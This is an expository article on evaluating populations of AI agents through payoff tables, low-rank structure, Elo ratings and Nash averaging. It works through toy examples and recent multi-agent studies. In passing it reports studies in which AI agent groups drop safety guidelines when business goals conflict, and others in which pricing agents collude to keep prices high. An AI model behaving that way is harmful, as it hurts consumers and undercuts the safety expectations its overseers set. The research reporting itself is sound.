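# Evaluating populations of AI agents through low-rank structure in interaction payoffs

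## What a payoff table says about a population of agents

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is the study of strategic situations through simulated or recorded play, used when the game can't be fully described mathematically. The analyst treats a whole agent as one strategy, whether the agent is a trading program, a Go engine or a language model with its instructions. The agents play each other many times, and the analyst averages the results into a table. That table defines an empirical game, or meta-game, in which a player's move is to choose an agent. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) report that the earliest published example they could find is in William Walsh's 2001 thesis on supply chains. Researchers have since applied the method to auctions, poker, Go and cyber-security.

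AI agents built on large language models now shop, search and post on people's behalf, and they increasingly interact with one another while doing so. Tests of a few pairings might predict what a large group of agents will do if the table of their payoffs has low rank, meaning roughly that a small number of patterns accounts for every row. A few tests may then be enough to place a new agent among the existing ones, and its remaining payoffs can be calculated without further tests. Whether the behavior of the whole population can also be predicted this way is a harder question.

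Tests of single agents carry over poorly to groups. Popular language-model leaderboards offer little guidance on how agents make decisions around other agents, according to *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models from 2025, each in a group of ten copies working together for 20 rounds. A model's general rating on Chatbot Arena explained about 2.5% of the variation in how well its group did. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while the stronger o3 reached only 17%. Eight models are too few to rule out a real correlation, but the results for those two are hard to reconcile with any simple rule that better agents make better groups. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) bases the finding in its title on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety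 guidelines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact in a sandbox over many rounds. This is thorough but expensive, and each new agent means assembling a new system.

### How fast the groups multiply

Fifty agents form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 distinct pairs. At one minute per test, a single computer would test them all in under a day.

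The number of tests grows quickly when agents meet in larger groups. Suppose six agents meet at a time and the same agent may fill several seats, as happens when several customers hire the same model. With n seats and s agents, the number of possible line-ups is the binomial coefficient C(n + s − 1, n), a formula that Wellman and colleagues give for games in which all seats are alike. For six seats and fifty agents, it comes to C(55, 6) = 28,989,675. At one minute per line-up, the tests would take about 55 years. Each line-up also needs more than one run, because results vary from run to run. For a small auction game with three seats and three bidding strategies, which has only ten line-ups, Wellman and colleagues used 10,000 simulations per line-up.

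In real studies, the number of line-ups quickly becomes too large to measure them all. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) examined a simulated market with 25 traders and ten trading strategies, which gives 52,451,256 line-ups. The study replaced the 25 traders with five, most of whom stood for a block of traders in the full market, which cut the number of line-ups to 7,150. This simplification works only to the extent that traders' payoffs in the small market are close to those in the full one. Assuming low rank similarly reduces the number of measurements needed, but somebody then has to check that the payoffs have the assumed structure.

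### A table for four agents

A payoff matrix is a table whose entry (i, j) is the average result agent i gets when it meets agent j. The result may be money, points or wins. If two traders bargain over a $10 surplus and the first gets $6 on average, the entry for the first against the second is 6.

For contests that end in a win or a loss, it often helps to replace the win probability p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to an even match, 1 to a win probability of 0.73, 2 to 0.88, and −1 to 0.27. If i beats j with probability p, then j beats i with probability 1 − p, so the entry for j against i is minus the entry for i against j. A matrix in which this holds for every pair is called antisymmetric.

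Four imaginary agents are enough to show most of what such tables can do. Place each at a point (u, v) in the plane: A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (2, 1). Let the log-odds of agent i beating agent j be

u_i v_j − v_i u_j,

which is the cross product of their two points. For D against B this gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, hence a win probability of 0.88. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game with this rule a disc game. The full table shows the log-odds of the row agent beating the column agent, with the win probability in parentheses.

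| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (0.50) | 1 (0.73) | −1 (0.27) | 1 (0.73) |
| B | −1 (0.27) | 0 (0.50) | 1 (0.73) | −2 (0.12) |
| C | 1 (0.73) | −1 (0.27) | 0 (0.50) | 1 (0.73) |
| D | −1 (0.27) | 2 (0.88) | −1 (0.27) | 0 (0.50) |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.73. These results are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. D beats B by the largest margin of any pair but loses to both A and C.

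Results are transitive when they fit one ordering from strongest to weakest. For example, a grandmaster beats a club player, the club player beats a beginner, and the grandmaster beats the beginner by a wider margin. An Elo rating, which gives each agent one number and predicts results from the differences, suits such results. Cycles also turn up among serious competitors. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined published results for two variants of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The variant that relied on a value network won 70% of its games against the one that relied on a policy network. The policy variant won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value variant.

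### What rank measures

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce every row. In the table above, rows A and B are enough, because row C is minus their sum and row D is twice row A plus row B. The rank is therefore two. It cannot be one, because antisymmetric matrices always have even rank. A perfectly transitive table also has rank two, unless all its agents are evenly matched.

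The reduction grows with the number of agents. If fifty agents were all points in the plane and followed the same rule, 100 coordinates would determine the payoffs for all 1,225 pairings.

Rank depends on the scale used for the payoffs. Converting the four-agent table from log-odds to win probabilities, then subtracting one half from each so that an even match still counts as zero, raises the rank from two to four, because the conversion compresses the large value more than the small ones. Two patterns still reproduce every entry of the new table to within three percentage points. Researchers who work with noisy data therefore usually use effective rank, the number of components needed to reproduce a matrix to a stated accuracy. Which scale to use is an empirical choice. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) lists the payoffs themselves, their log-odds and their odds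 as candidates for low-rank structure.

### Equilibrium and mixed motives

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two companies each send one of the four agents into a contest and care only about winning. No single agent is a safe choice, since A loses to C, B to A, C to B, and D to A. A company that picks A, B or C at random with equal probability is safe, because against that mix A, B and C each win exactly half the time and D wins 47%. If both companies choose this way, neither can do better by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

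Contests like this one are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025), two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that interactions among AI agents are shifting from mostly cooperative to mixed-motive as more agents act for different people.

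In a mixed-motive game the payoff matrix is no longer antisymmetric, and each player may need a separate matrix. "Rank" can then mean two things. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) distinguishes the rank of each player's matrix, which matters for filling in untested pairings, from the rank of the sum of the two matrices, which measures how far a game departs from zero-sum. The four-agent table has rank two in the first sense and zero in the second, since the two sides' payoffs cancel. A low rank of the sum does little to narrow down what players will do, because games in which that rank is one can have exponentially many Nash equilibria.

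### Three claims that need separate evidence

A payoff matrix can have low rank even if a few tests can't recover it, and a matrix recovered from a few tests may not predict how a population behaves. Much of the appeal of low-rank evaluation comes from conflating these three properties.

Showing that a matrix has low rank requires measuring enough of it to count the patterns, and the finding applies only to the agents, scale and game measured. Adding an agent can raise the rank. For example, a fifth agent might play even with A, B and C but beat D. Only an agent at the point (0, 0) is even with both A and B, and that agent would also be even with D. The fifth agent therefore has no place in the plane, and the rank rises to four. Balduzzi and colleagues make a related point in their 2019 paper, warning that an agent that looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody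 has tested yet. For example, an evaluator who had seen only A and B would conclude that A was simply the better agent.

Whether missing results can be recovered depends on which tests are run. Suppose the results among A, B and C are known and D is new. Tests of D against A and B give log-odds of −1 and 2. If the table has rank two, D's row must be twice row A plus row B. Since A and B have log-odds of −1 and 1 against C, D's log-odds against C are 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which is correct and did not require playing the match. If the two tests had instead been against A and an exact copy of A, the second would have added no information, and D's result against C would have remained undetermined. Low rank alone does not remove this ambiguity. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a study of recommender systems, gives an example of a four-by-four matrix of rank two where a completion has the right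 rank and matches every known entry but still gets missing entries wrong.

*Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD* (2019) summarizes theorems showing that a square matrix with n rows and rank r can be recovered from a number of randomly chosen entries proportional to nr times a power of log n. The theorems also require conditions on the matrix that broadly exclude tables whose information is concentrated in a few unusual entries. An evaluator rarely knows beforehand that these conditions hold, so the convincing evidence is a held-out test, in which the evaluator leaves some pairings out of the fitting and compares the predictions for them with the actual results.

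Predicting how a population will behave requires more than an accurate payoff table. It also requires a rule for how results between pairs change what agents do next, or which agents become common, and some assurance that a group does nothing its pairs would not lead one to expect. Language-model agents give reason for caution about both the rule and the assurance. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents met two at a time, chose one of two words, and scored points for matching. Yet for one pair of words, populations of Meta's Llama 3.1 settled on the word that single agents had initially disfavored, but only when the group had six or more members. The agents remembered recent encounters, so their later choices depended on whom they had already met, and a table of first meetings would not have shown the reversal.

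An agent may also respond to the number of others around it. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on the small open model Mistral 7B whether to share a political post, given how many of the accounts they followed had already shared it. When 2 of 10 had shared, the probability that the agent shared was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had shared, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Predictions that used only this fraction were inaccurate, while predictions from responses measured at each number of contacts closely matched simulations of 1,000 agents, including the point at which a post began to spread widely.

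So a compact description can be enough to predict how a population behaves. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from more than 10,000 simulated communities, most of them with 32 agents, that exchanged messages about mathematics problems and political statements. A model borrowed from the physics of magnets, with a few interaction parameters, predicted opinions on questions and in types of network that were not used to fit it. But neither result shows that a table of isolated pairings would have been enough, because El and colleagues fitted their model to agents that were already talking in groups, and Baumann and Starnini measured each agent's response to a crowd.

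## How the payoffs between agents are measured

Analysts usually fill in a payoff table by running the agents in a simulator, a program that sets up the auction, market or game, gives each agent the information it would have, and records what each one earns. They can also use records of real play, as *α-Rank* (2019), a paper on ranking agents, notes for wins and losses at Go.

### From agents to a table and back again

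The analyst first chooses the agents and runs every pairing many times, or every combination of agents if the game has more than two players. Each run redraws the game's random elements, such as the value of the goods for sale. The analyst records the average payoffs in a table, then computes the Nash equilibria of the resulting empirical game or simulates a population in which the agents that earn more spread. Next, the analyst searches for a new agent that would earn more against the equilibrium than the agents already in the table. If the search finds one, the analyst adds it, tests it against the others, solves the larger game and searches again.

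Suppose the analyst starts with only A and B from the four imaginary agents A to D. A beats B, so in equilibrium both players choose A. The analyst then searches for an agent that beats A and finds C. Adding C to the table changes the equilibrium to the even mix of A, B and C described earlier. D loses slightly on average against that mix, so adding it doesn't change the equilibrium. If nobody can find a further candidate, the search stops.

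Wellman and colleagues simulated an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. Each bids a fixed fraction of what the next good is worth to it: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium among these three fractions. A bidder who switched to 0.4 could still have earned more, but 10,000 simulations put its average earnings at 50.48, slightly below 51.5. The simulations were worth running because averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 would have predicted 47.85, an error more than twice the gap between 50.48 and 51.5.

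The method grew out of research on electronic markets. In 2002 Walsh and researchers at IBM were the first to argue explicitly for looking for equilibria in games estimated from simulation. They studied pricing and bidding games with up to 20 agents and three strategies. From 2003 on, Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the approach, first for simultaneous auctions and then for the Trading Agent Competition, where research teams' programs traded against one another. Their analysis helped explain why the competition's 2003 supply-chain game was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting. In the early studies, people wrote the strategies by hand. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind combined the search for equilibria with deep reinforcement learning, so that each round trains a new agent against a mix of the existing ones.

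### How many games an entry needs

Suppose two agents play n games that end in a win or a loss, and the first wins each with probability p. The share of games it wins has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which for 100 games at even odds is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. An agent that wins 55 games out of 100 may therefore be no better than its opponent. At this precision, a full table for 50 agents takes 1,225 × 100 = 122,500 games. The error shrinks only with the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 25 times as many games, about 3.1 million.

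A large table also gives chance more opportunities. If all 50 agents were exactly evenly matched, about 70 of the 1,225 entries would still be off by 0.10 or more after 100 games each. An analyst may want every entry to be right at once. For results between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Wellman and colleagues give says that K entries will all be within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, if each pairing plays at least

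ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

games. With 1,225 entries, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to 2,160 games per pairing, or about 2.6 million in all.

Errors in the entries can produce false equilibria. In 100 random auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria after 100 simulations per line-up and steadily fewer as they increased the number to 1,000. Worst-case bounds tend to overstate the problem, however. For a two-strategy auction with only 20 simulations per line-up, one such bound allowed payoff errors of about 5.6. Wellman and colleagues instead estimated, by repeatedly resampling the 20 recorded results, that a player could gain about 0.24 by deviating from the equilibrium they had found, compared with a true gain of 0.01.

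Analysts can also get more information from each run by correcting for luck. One run of the supply-chain game took seven hours of computing, and adjusting the results for the level of customer demand reduced the number of runs needed by up to half. Testing only the pairings relevant to the question also saves computing.

Noise is a particular problem for low-rank evaluation. Even if the true table for 50 agents had rank two, the measured one would almost certainly have rank 50, because independent errors follow no common pattern. With a standard error of 0.05 per entry, a real pattern that shifts typical results by a percentage point or less can't be distinguished from the noise. Converting to log-odds also makes the noise uneven. After 100 games, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 for an even match but about 1 when one side wins 99% of the time, and an agent that wins all 100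 games has infinite estimated log-odds. A low-rank model fitted to log-odds therefore has to give lopsided pairings less weight.

Language models add their own randomness, since the same model may respond differently to the same prompt. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, ran every pairing of ten open-weight models 300 times in each of five games. The share of model pairs they could reliably tell apart stopped rising at about 150 runs. By comparison, they cite evidence that about five repetitions already make scores on question-answering benchmarks much more stable.

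### Two numbers for each pairing

Some studies of language models use zero-sum contests, which need only one number per pairing. *Game of Phones* (2026) pits a phone scammer against a bot that baits scammers. It uses a single matrix of the scammer's payoffs, which the baiter tries to minimize.

Most dealings between AI agents are different because the two sides can create or destroy value together. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) analyzes one example, a bargaining game in which two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round of delay. If they never agree, both get nothing. If the sum is $100 and loses 10% of its value per round, an even split in the first round gives each agent $50. If the first agent instead holds out until the third round and gets 60%, its share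 is worth 0.81 × 60 = $48.60 and the other's is worth 0.81 × 40 = $32.40. Holding out costs the first agent $1.40 and the second $17.60, so an evaluator who recorded only the first agent's payoff would miss most of the loss.

This means the table takes more runs to fill. In a fair win-or-lose contest, an agent has even odds against a copy of itself, so there is no need to run that match. But two copies of a negotiator may settle at once or never settle, so self-play has to be tested too. Fifty agents then make 1,275 pairings and 2,500 payoffs. If the seats differ, as they do for a buyer and a seller, every agent has to play both roles against every other. That makes 2,500 pairings and 5,000 payoffs, half in the buyer's matrix and half in the seller's. Running each pairing 100 times takes 250,000 runs. One matrix may have low rank even if the other does not.

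### Recent tables for language models

*CoopEval* treats the choice of a model as a move in a game. Each user picks one of six language models to play for them, and every model is told to maximize its own points. The six models, from 2024 and 2025, include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games in which individual and collective interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about paying into a common fund. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. The researchers ran the games in their plain form and with arrangements that can support cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in the plain games, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 0.80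 when they could sign binding contracts.

Those averages assume that a model is equally likely to meet any of the six. When the researchers instead simulated users who moved toward better-earning models, the average under repetition rose to 0.99. The models' ranking also changed. In the common-fund game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was second-best against the even mix of opponents and second-worst once the population had adapted, although both rankings used the same payoffs. So even with a complete and accurate payoff table, which agent is better depends on the population.

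Payoffs under the reputation rule in *CoopEval* don't fit into a table. Players meet a new partner each round and can see how that partner has treated others, so what a model earns from a partner depends on whom both have met before. *CoopEval* reports average payoffs for this arrangement but finds no sensible way to build a meta-game from it.

Shapira and colleagues used a larger existing dataset of 80,100 simulated games among 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. Besides bargaining, the games cover trade between a buyer and a seller, and persuasion, in which a seller who knows a product's quality tries to talk a buyer into buying it. The rules vary in what the agents know, how they may communicate and how long a game can last, which gives 28 "markets". Each market has a separate payoff matrix for each role. Each entry is the simple average payoff for one pair of models, pooled over different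 stakes and degrees of patience. There are 13 × 13 × 28 = 4,732 entries per role, so each is based on about 17 games on average.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines whether two firms that choose their pricing programs rationally would end up colluding, meaning that prices stay above the competitive level. Each agent is a starting policy, learned in earlier play, together with a rule for adapting it. Most of the agents used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn. The researchers trained 1,000 starting policies and sorted them by how much they colluded and how well they withstood exploitation. They then drew 40 sets of agents from these groups and built a payoff table for each set. In one equilibrium, the agents' profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They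 also built a smaller table for language-model agents, all versions of GPT-5-mini.

| Study | Agents | Games | Runs behind an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | 6 models | 4 social dilemmas, plain and with support for cooperation | 3 |
| Shapira and colleagues | 13 models | Bargaining, trade and persuasion in 28 markets | About 17 on average |
| Luo and colleagues, language-model part | 6 versions of GPT-5-mini | Pricing over 50 rounds | 40 |
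| Mammadli and colleagues | 10 models | 5 one-round games | 300 |

*CoopEval* runs each combination only three times, so its individual entries are unreliable and it bases its conclusions on aggregates. Noise is a bigger problem for Shapira and colleagues, who compute equilibria from individual entries. Their confidence intervals for how often an effect occurs treat the estimated payoffs as exact. Measuring the rank of these tables would also require dealing with the noise.

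### What the set-up does to the table

An empirical game describes only the agents in it, and adding agents can move its equilibrium further from an equilibrium of the full game. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. When the game includes only the first, a player could gain 3 points by switching to a strategy outside it. Adding the second strategy raises the possible gain at the new equilibrium to 4, and adding the third raises it to 5. The possible gain falls to zero only when the fourth is added. All the language-model studies above started from a fixed list of models or prompts, and none trained new agents to find profitable deviations from the equilibria it reported.

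Adding an agent can change the payoffs even if nobody uses it. Shapira and colleagues imagine a regulator who chooses the market rules that give the fairest equilibrium. In one bargaining example with four models, the two sides earned 0.49 and 0.50. A fifth model would have made the outcome less fair under the existing rules, so the regulator switched to different ones. Neither side used the fifth model under the new rules, but the payoffs changed to 0.52 and 0.46. Across more than 50,000 such additions for each type of game and regulatory goal, one side's payoff often rose while the other's fell. In some settings, up to about three in ten of those shifts came from adding a model that neither side used.

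Whether an agent looks weak also depends on which agents it plays against. In the study by Luo and colleagues, Q-learning agents with random starting policies did badly against other Q-learning agents. But one such agent became part of the equilibrium when the other agents used UCB, an algorithm that favors prices it has rarely tried.

With language models, the prompt is part of the agent. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini different advice and different records of earlier play, and treated each combination as a separate agent. With neither advice nor a record, its average profit against the six versions was about 11% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Another version was given advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it, and a record of play against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. Its average was about 37%. The margins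 of error are three to five points, so the difference is real, and it is as large as one might expect between two different models. A table with one row per model therefore does not show how the same models would do with other instructions.

Evaluators need to test a model even when they know its family and size. In the game of Chicken, where two players who both "dare" do worst, Mammadli and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions never did. Results depend just as much on the game, and Llama 3.3 70B came first of the ten models in a game where two firms decide how much to produce, but ninth in Chicken. The definition of payoff can also reverse a conclusion. Larger models earned somewhat more on average (correlation 0.37), but the correlation with size was −0.54 once the researchers counted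 the cost of running the models.

Roles can change the result even when both sides choose from the same kinds of agents. When Luo and colleagues gave one firm lower costs than the other, that firm did best with policies that colluded little, and collusion broke down. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found collusion at about 76% of the monopoly level despite a larger cost gap, but they had assigned both firms the same algorithm and settings. Letting each firm choose its own agent made collusion much harder to sustain.

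The length of play had less effect in *CoopEval*, at least for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where results barely changed as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. It mattered more in the pricing games. Luo and colleagues usually measured profits after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When they measured profits after 3,000 rounds instead, agents had less time to adapt, so the equilibrium shifted toward Q-learning agents that withstand exploitation from the start, and collusion was weaker. The GPT-5-mini agents played only 50 rounds, but all of them had stopped changing their policies after about 30.

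## How Elo reduces the table to one number per agent, and where it fails

Most people who consult a payoff table only want to know which agents are best. For contests with a winner and a loser, the usual summary is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo published the system for chess in 1961, and it is now also used for Go, video games and language models. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that Elo is defined only for two-player zero-sum games, so it does not apply to bargaining, where both sides can gain.

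### From results to ratings

Elo's predicted probability that agent i beats agent j is

p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r_i and r_j are the two ratings, and the function σ converts log-odds back into a probability. Chess organizations use the same formula on a stretched scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points on this scale, and a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning.

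After each game, the two ratings move by equal amounts in opposite directions:

r_i ← r_i + K(S − p_ij), r_j ← r_j − K(S − p_ij),

where S is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32 on the chess scale, a favorite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. If it really does win 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

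Statisticians know the prediction formula as the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who gave each player a positive strength and set its chance of winning to its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized the model in 1952. Its ratings are the logarithms of Zermelo's strengths. A Bradley–Terry fit chooses all the ratings at once to make the recorded results as probable as possible, while Elo's update approaches the same ratings one game at a time. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where users vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. It ranks the models by a Bradley–Terry fit.

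If every pair plays equally often, the ratings settle when each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, as Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2018. Any two tables with the same totals therefore produce the same ratings, even if the results between particular pairs differ. Rock, paper and scissors each win half their games, so they get equal ratings, and Elo gives each side a 50% chance in matches whose outcome is certain.

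### When one number is enough

Elo is exact when log-odds add up along every chain of three agents. Writing L_ij for the log-odds of i beating j, the condition is

L_ij + L_jk = L_ik.

Under Elo, if one agent beats a second with log-odds of 1 (73%) and the second beats a third with log-odds of 1, the first must beat the third with log-odds of 2 (88%). The four imaginary agents A to D break this rule. A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1 each, but A's log-odds against C are −1 instead of 2.

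When the rule holds, 49 numbers determine the win probabilities for all 1,225 pairings of 50 agents, because only differences between ratings matter. A new agent also needs to be measured well against only one opponent, because its log-odds of beating that opponent determine its rating and therefore its win probabilities against everyone else.

A table like this has rank two, since each row is a constant minus the same list of ratings. A table can order agents from strongest to weakest and still have a higher rank. Suppose each of four agents beats everyone below it 73% of the time. The table has no cycles, but its rank is four. If the log-odds added up along the order, as Elo assumes, the best agent would beat the worst 95% of the time.

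### Splitting the table into ratings and cycles

The Hodge decomposition separates what ratings can explain from what they can't. It takes its name from a branch of geometry in which a flow splits into a downhill part and a rotating part. For a table of log-odds, the split is

L_ij = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij,

where r_i is the average of row i, including the zero for the agent against itself. The leftover entries c_ij form the cyclic part, and each of its rows sums to zero. The sum of the squared entries of the whole table equals the sum for the rating part plus the sum for the cyclic part, so one can state what share each part accounts for.

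In the four-agent example, the row averages give ratings of 0.25 for A, −0.5 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D.

| Pairing | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part | First agent's win probability | Prediction from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| A against C | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| A against D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| B against C | 1 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
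| B against D | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| C against D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The squared log-odds for the six pairings add up to 9, and the rating part accounts for 1.5 of that, or one sixth. The ratings predict an even match between A and C, but C wins 73% of the time. They also predict the wrong winner between B and C. The other four predictions favor the right agent but understate its advantage.

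Ratings fitted to wins and losses differ slightly from these averages. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) warn in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses may not recover the rating part of a table that contains cycles, even if every pair plays equally often. For the four agents, the fit gives 0.24, −0.39, 0.24 and −0.08. D drops below zero because its big win over B has less weight as a win rate than as log-odds. Okahara and colleagues instead estimate the rating and cyclic parts together, with a penalty that keeps the cyclic part small unless the data support a larger one.

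### A cycle among Go programs

The Go results described earlier, from programs of the mid-2010s, include a real cycle among three programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo's predictions with published results for eight programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo, and looked closely at these three.

| Pairing | Observed share of wins for the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 |
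| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. No set of ratings could have predicted all three correctly, because the programs beat each other in a cycle and each would need a higher rating than the one it beat. Multidimensional Elo, an extension that adds two numbers per program, predicted all three winners.

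### Ratings depend on who plays whom

Cycles also make ratings depend on the match schedule, even when no agent changes how it plays. Suppose A plays B and B plays C, but A and C never meet. A is then rated 1 above B, and B 1 above C, so A leads C by 2, or about 347 points on the chess scale. Elo therefore predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 27%. If A and B never meet instead, B comes first and A last. If B and C never meet, C comes first and B last.

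Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which Elo's expected changes are zero. They also proved that if the log-odds aren't additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. This matters for language-model leaderboards because they don't pair models evenly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena's method selects which models to compare before fitting their scores. If preferences between models contain cycles, the selection rule affects the ranking even with unlimited votes.

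### A wrong order without any cycle

Elo can also misrank agents that have a perfectly clear order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe games with three players in which the first narrowly beats both others and the second crushes the third. Suppose the first wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and the second wins 95% against the third. Fitting Elo to these results, with every pair playing equally often, gives:

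| Pairing | True win probability | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First against second | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| First against third | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Second against third | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The second player's rating is about 77 points higher than the first's on the chess scale, although the first usually beats both others. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proved that Elo ranks players by their average win rate under such a schedule. The first player averages 55% and the second 70%, so the second ranks higher. If the first beats each of the others with probability g and the second beats the third with probability d, Elo wrongly ranks the second above the first whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. At g = 0.55, any d above 0.65 is enough. This can't happen once the first player wins more than two thirds of its games against each opponent.

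The "cyclic part" of the Hodge decomposition can therefore be large even when there is no cycle. In this game, it measures how far the log-odds are from being additive. Elo ranks players correctly, given an even schedule and enough games, if a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. The three-player game doesn't meet this condition because the second player does much better than the first against the third.

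Whether Elo's order is wrong depends partly on what the evaluator wants. The second player is the better choice for facing a random opponent from this list, because it wins more often, but the first is better if the evaluator wants an agent that no opponent can expect to beat.

### Copies of a weak opponent

An agent's average result depends on which opponents are in the table, so adding copies of a weak agent raises the rating of whoever beats it. B has the lowest rating of the four agents, and D beats it by the widest margin. If three exact copies of B join the table, D's average log-odds rise from 0 to 0.86 and A's from 0.25 to 0.57. C loses to B, so its average falls from 0.25 to −0.29. D moves from third place to first, and C drops from joint first to joint last with B.

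Copies of an agent can also make Elo's predictions less accurate for games between other agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a strong agent beats a middling one 55% of the time, the middling one beats a weak one 52% of the time, and the strong one beats the weak one 90% of the time. With ten copies of the middling agent, Elo predicts that the strong agent will beat the weak one only 63% of the time. This is because nearly all the data now come from games against the middling agent, and adding the log-odds from those games alone would give 57%.

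Leaderboards contain many near-copies, such as several sizes of one model or successive versions of it. Developers who tune agents to maximize an Elo rating may end up training them to beat whichever opponents are most common.

### Rating agents against an equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. The evaluator treats the log-odds table as a zero-sum game, finds a Nash equilibrium and rates each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix of agents. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Copies of an agent then share the weight the original would have had, so adding them changes no agent's rating.

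For A to D, an even mix of A, B and C is an equilibrium on the log-odds scale, and every agent averages 0 against it. All four therefore get the same rating, and adding copies of B doesn't change this. Equal ratings are reasonable for agents that beat each other in a cycle, but they don't help predict any particular match. In a game where log-odds add up, the equilibrium contains only the best agent, or the agents tied for best, and the other agents' ratings measure how badly they do against the best.

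The same method can rate agents on tasks by letting one player pick the agent and the other pick the hardest tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first. They concluded that the programs had seemed superior at the time because the test suite contained too many games that suited them.

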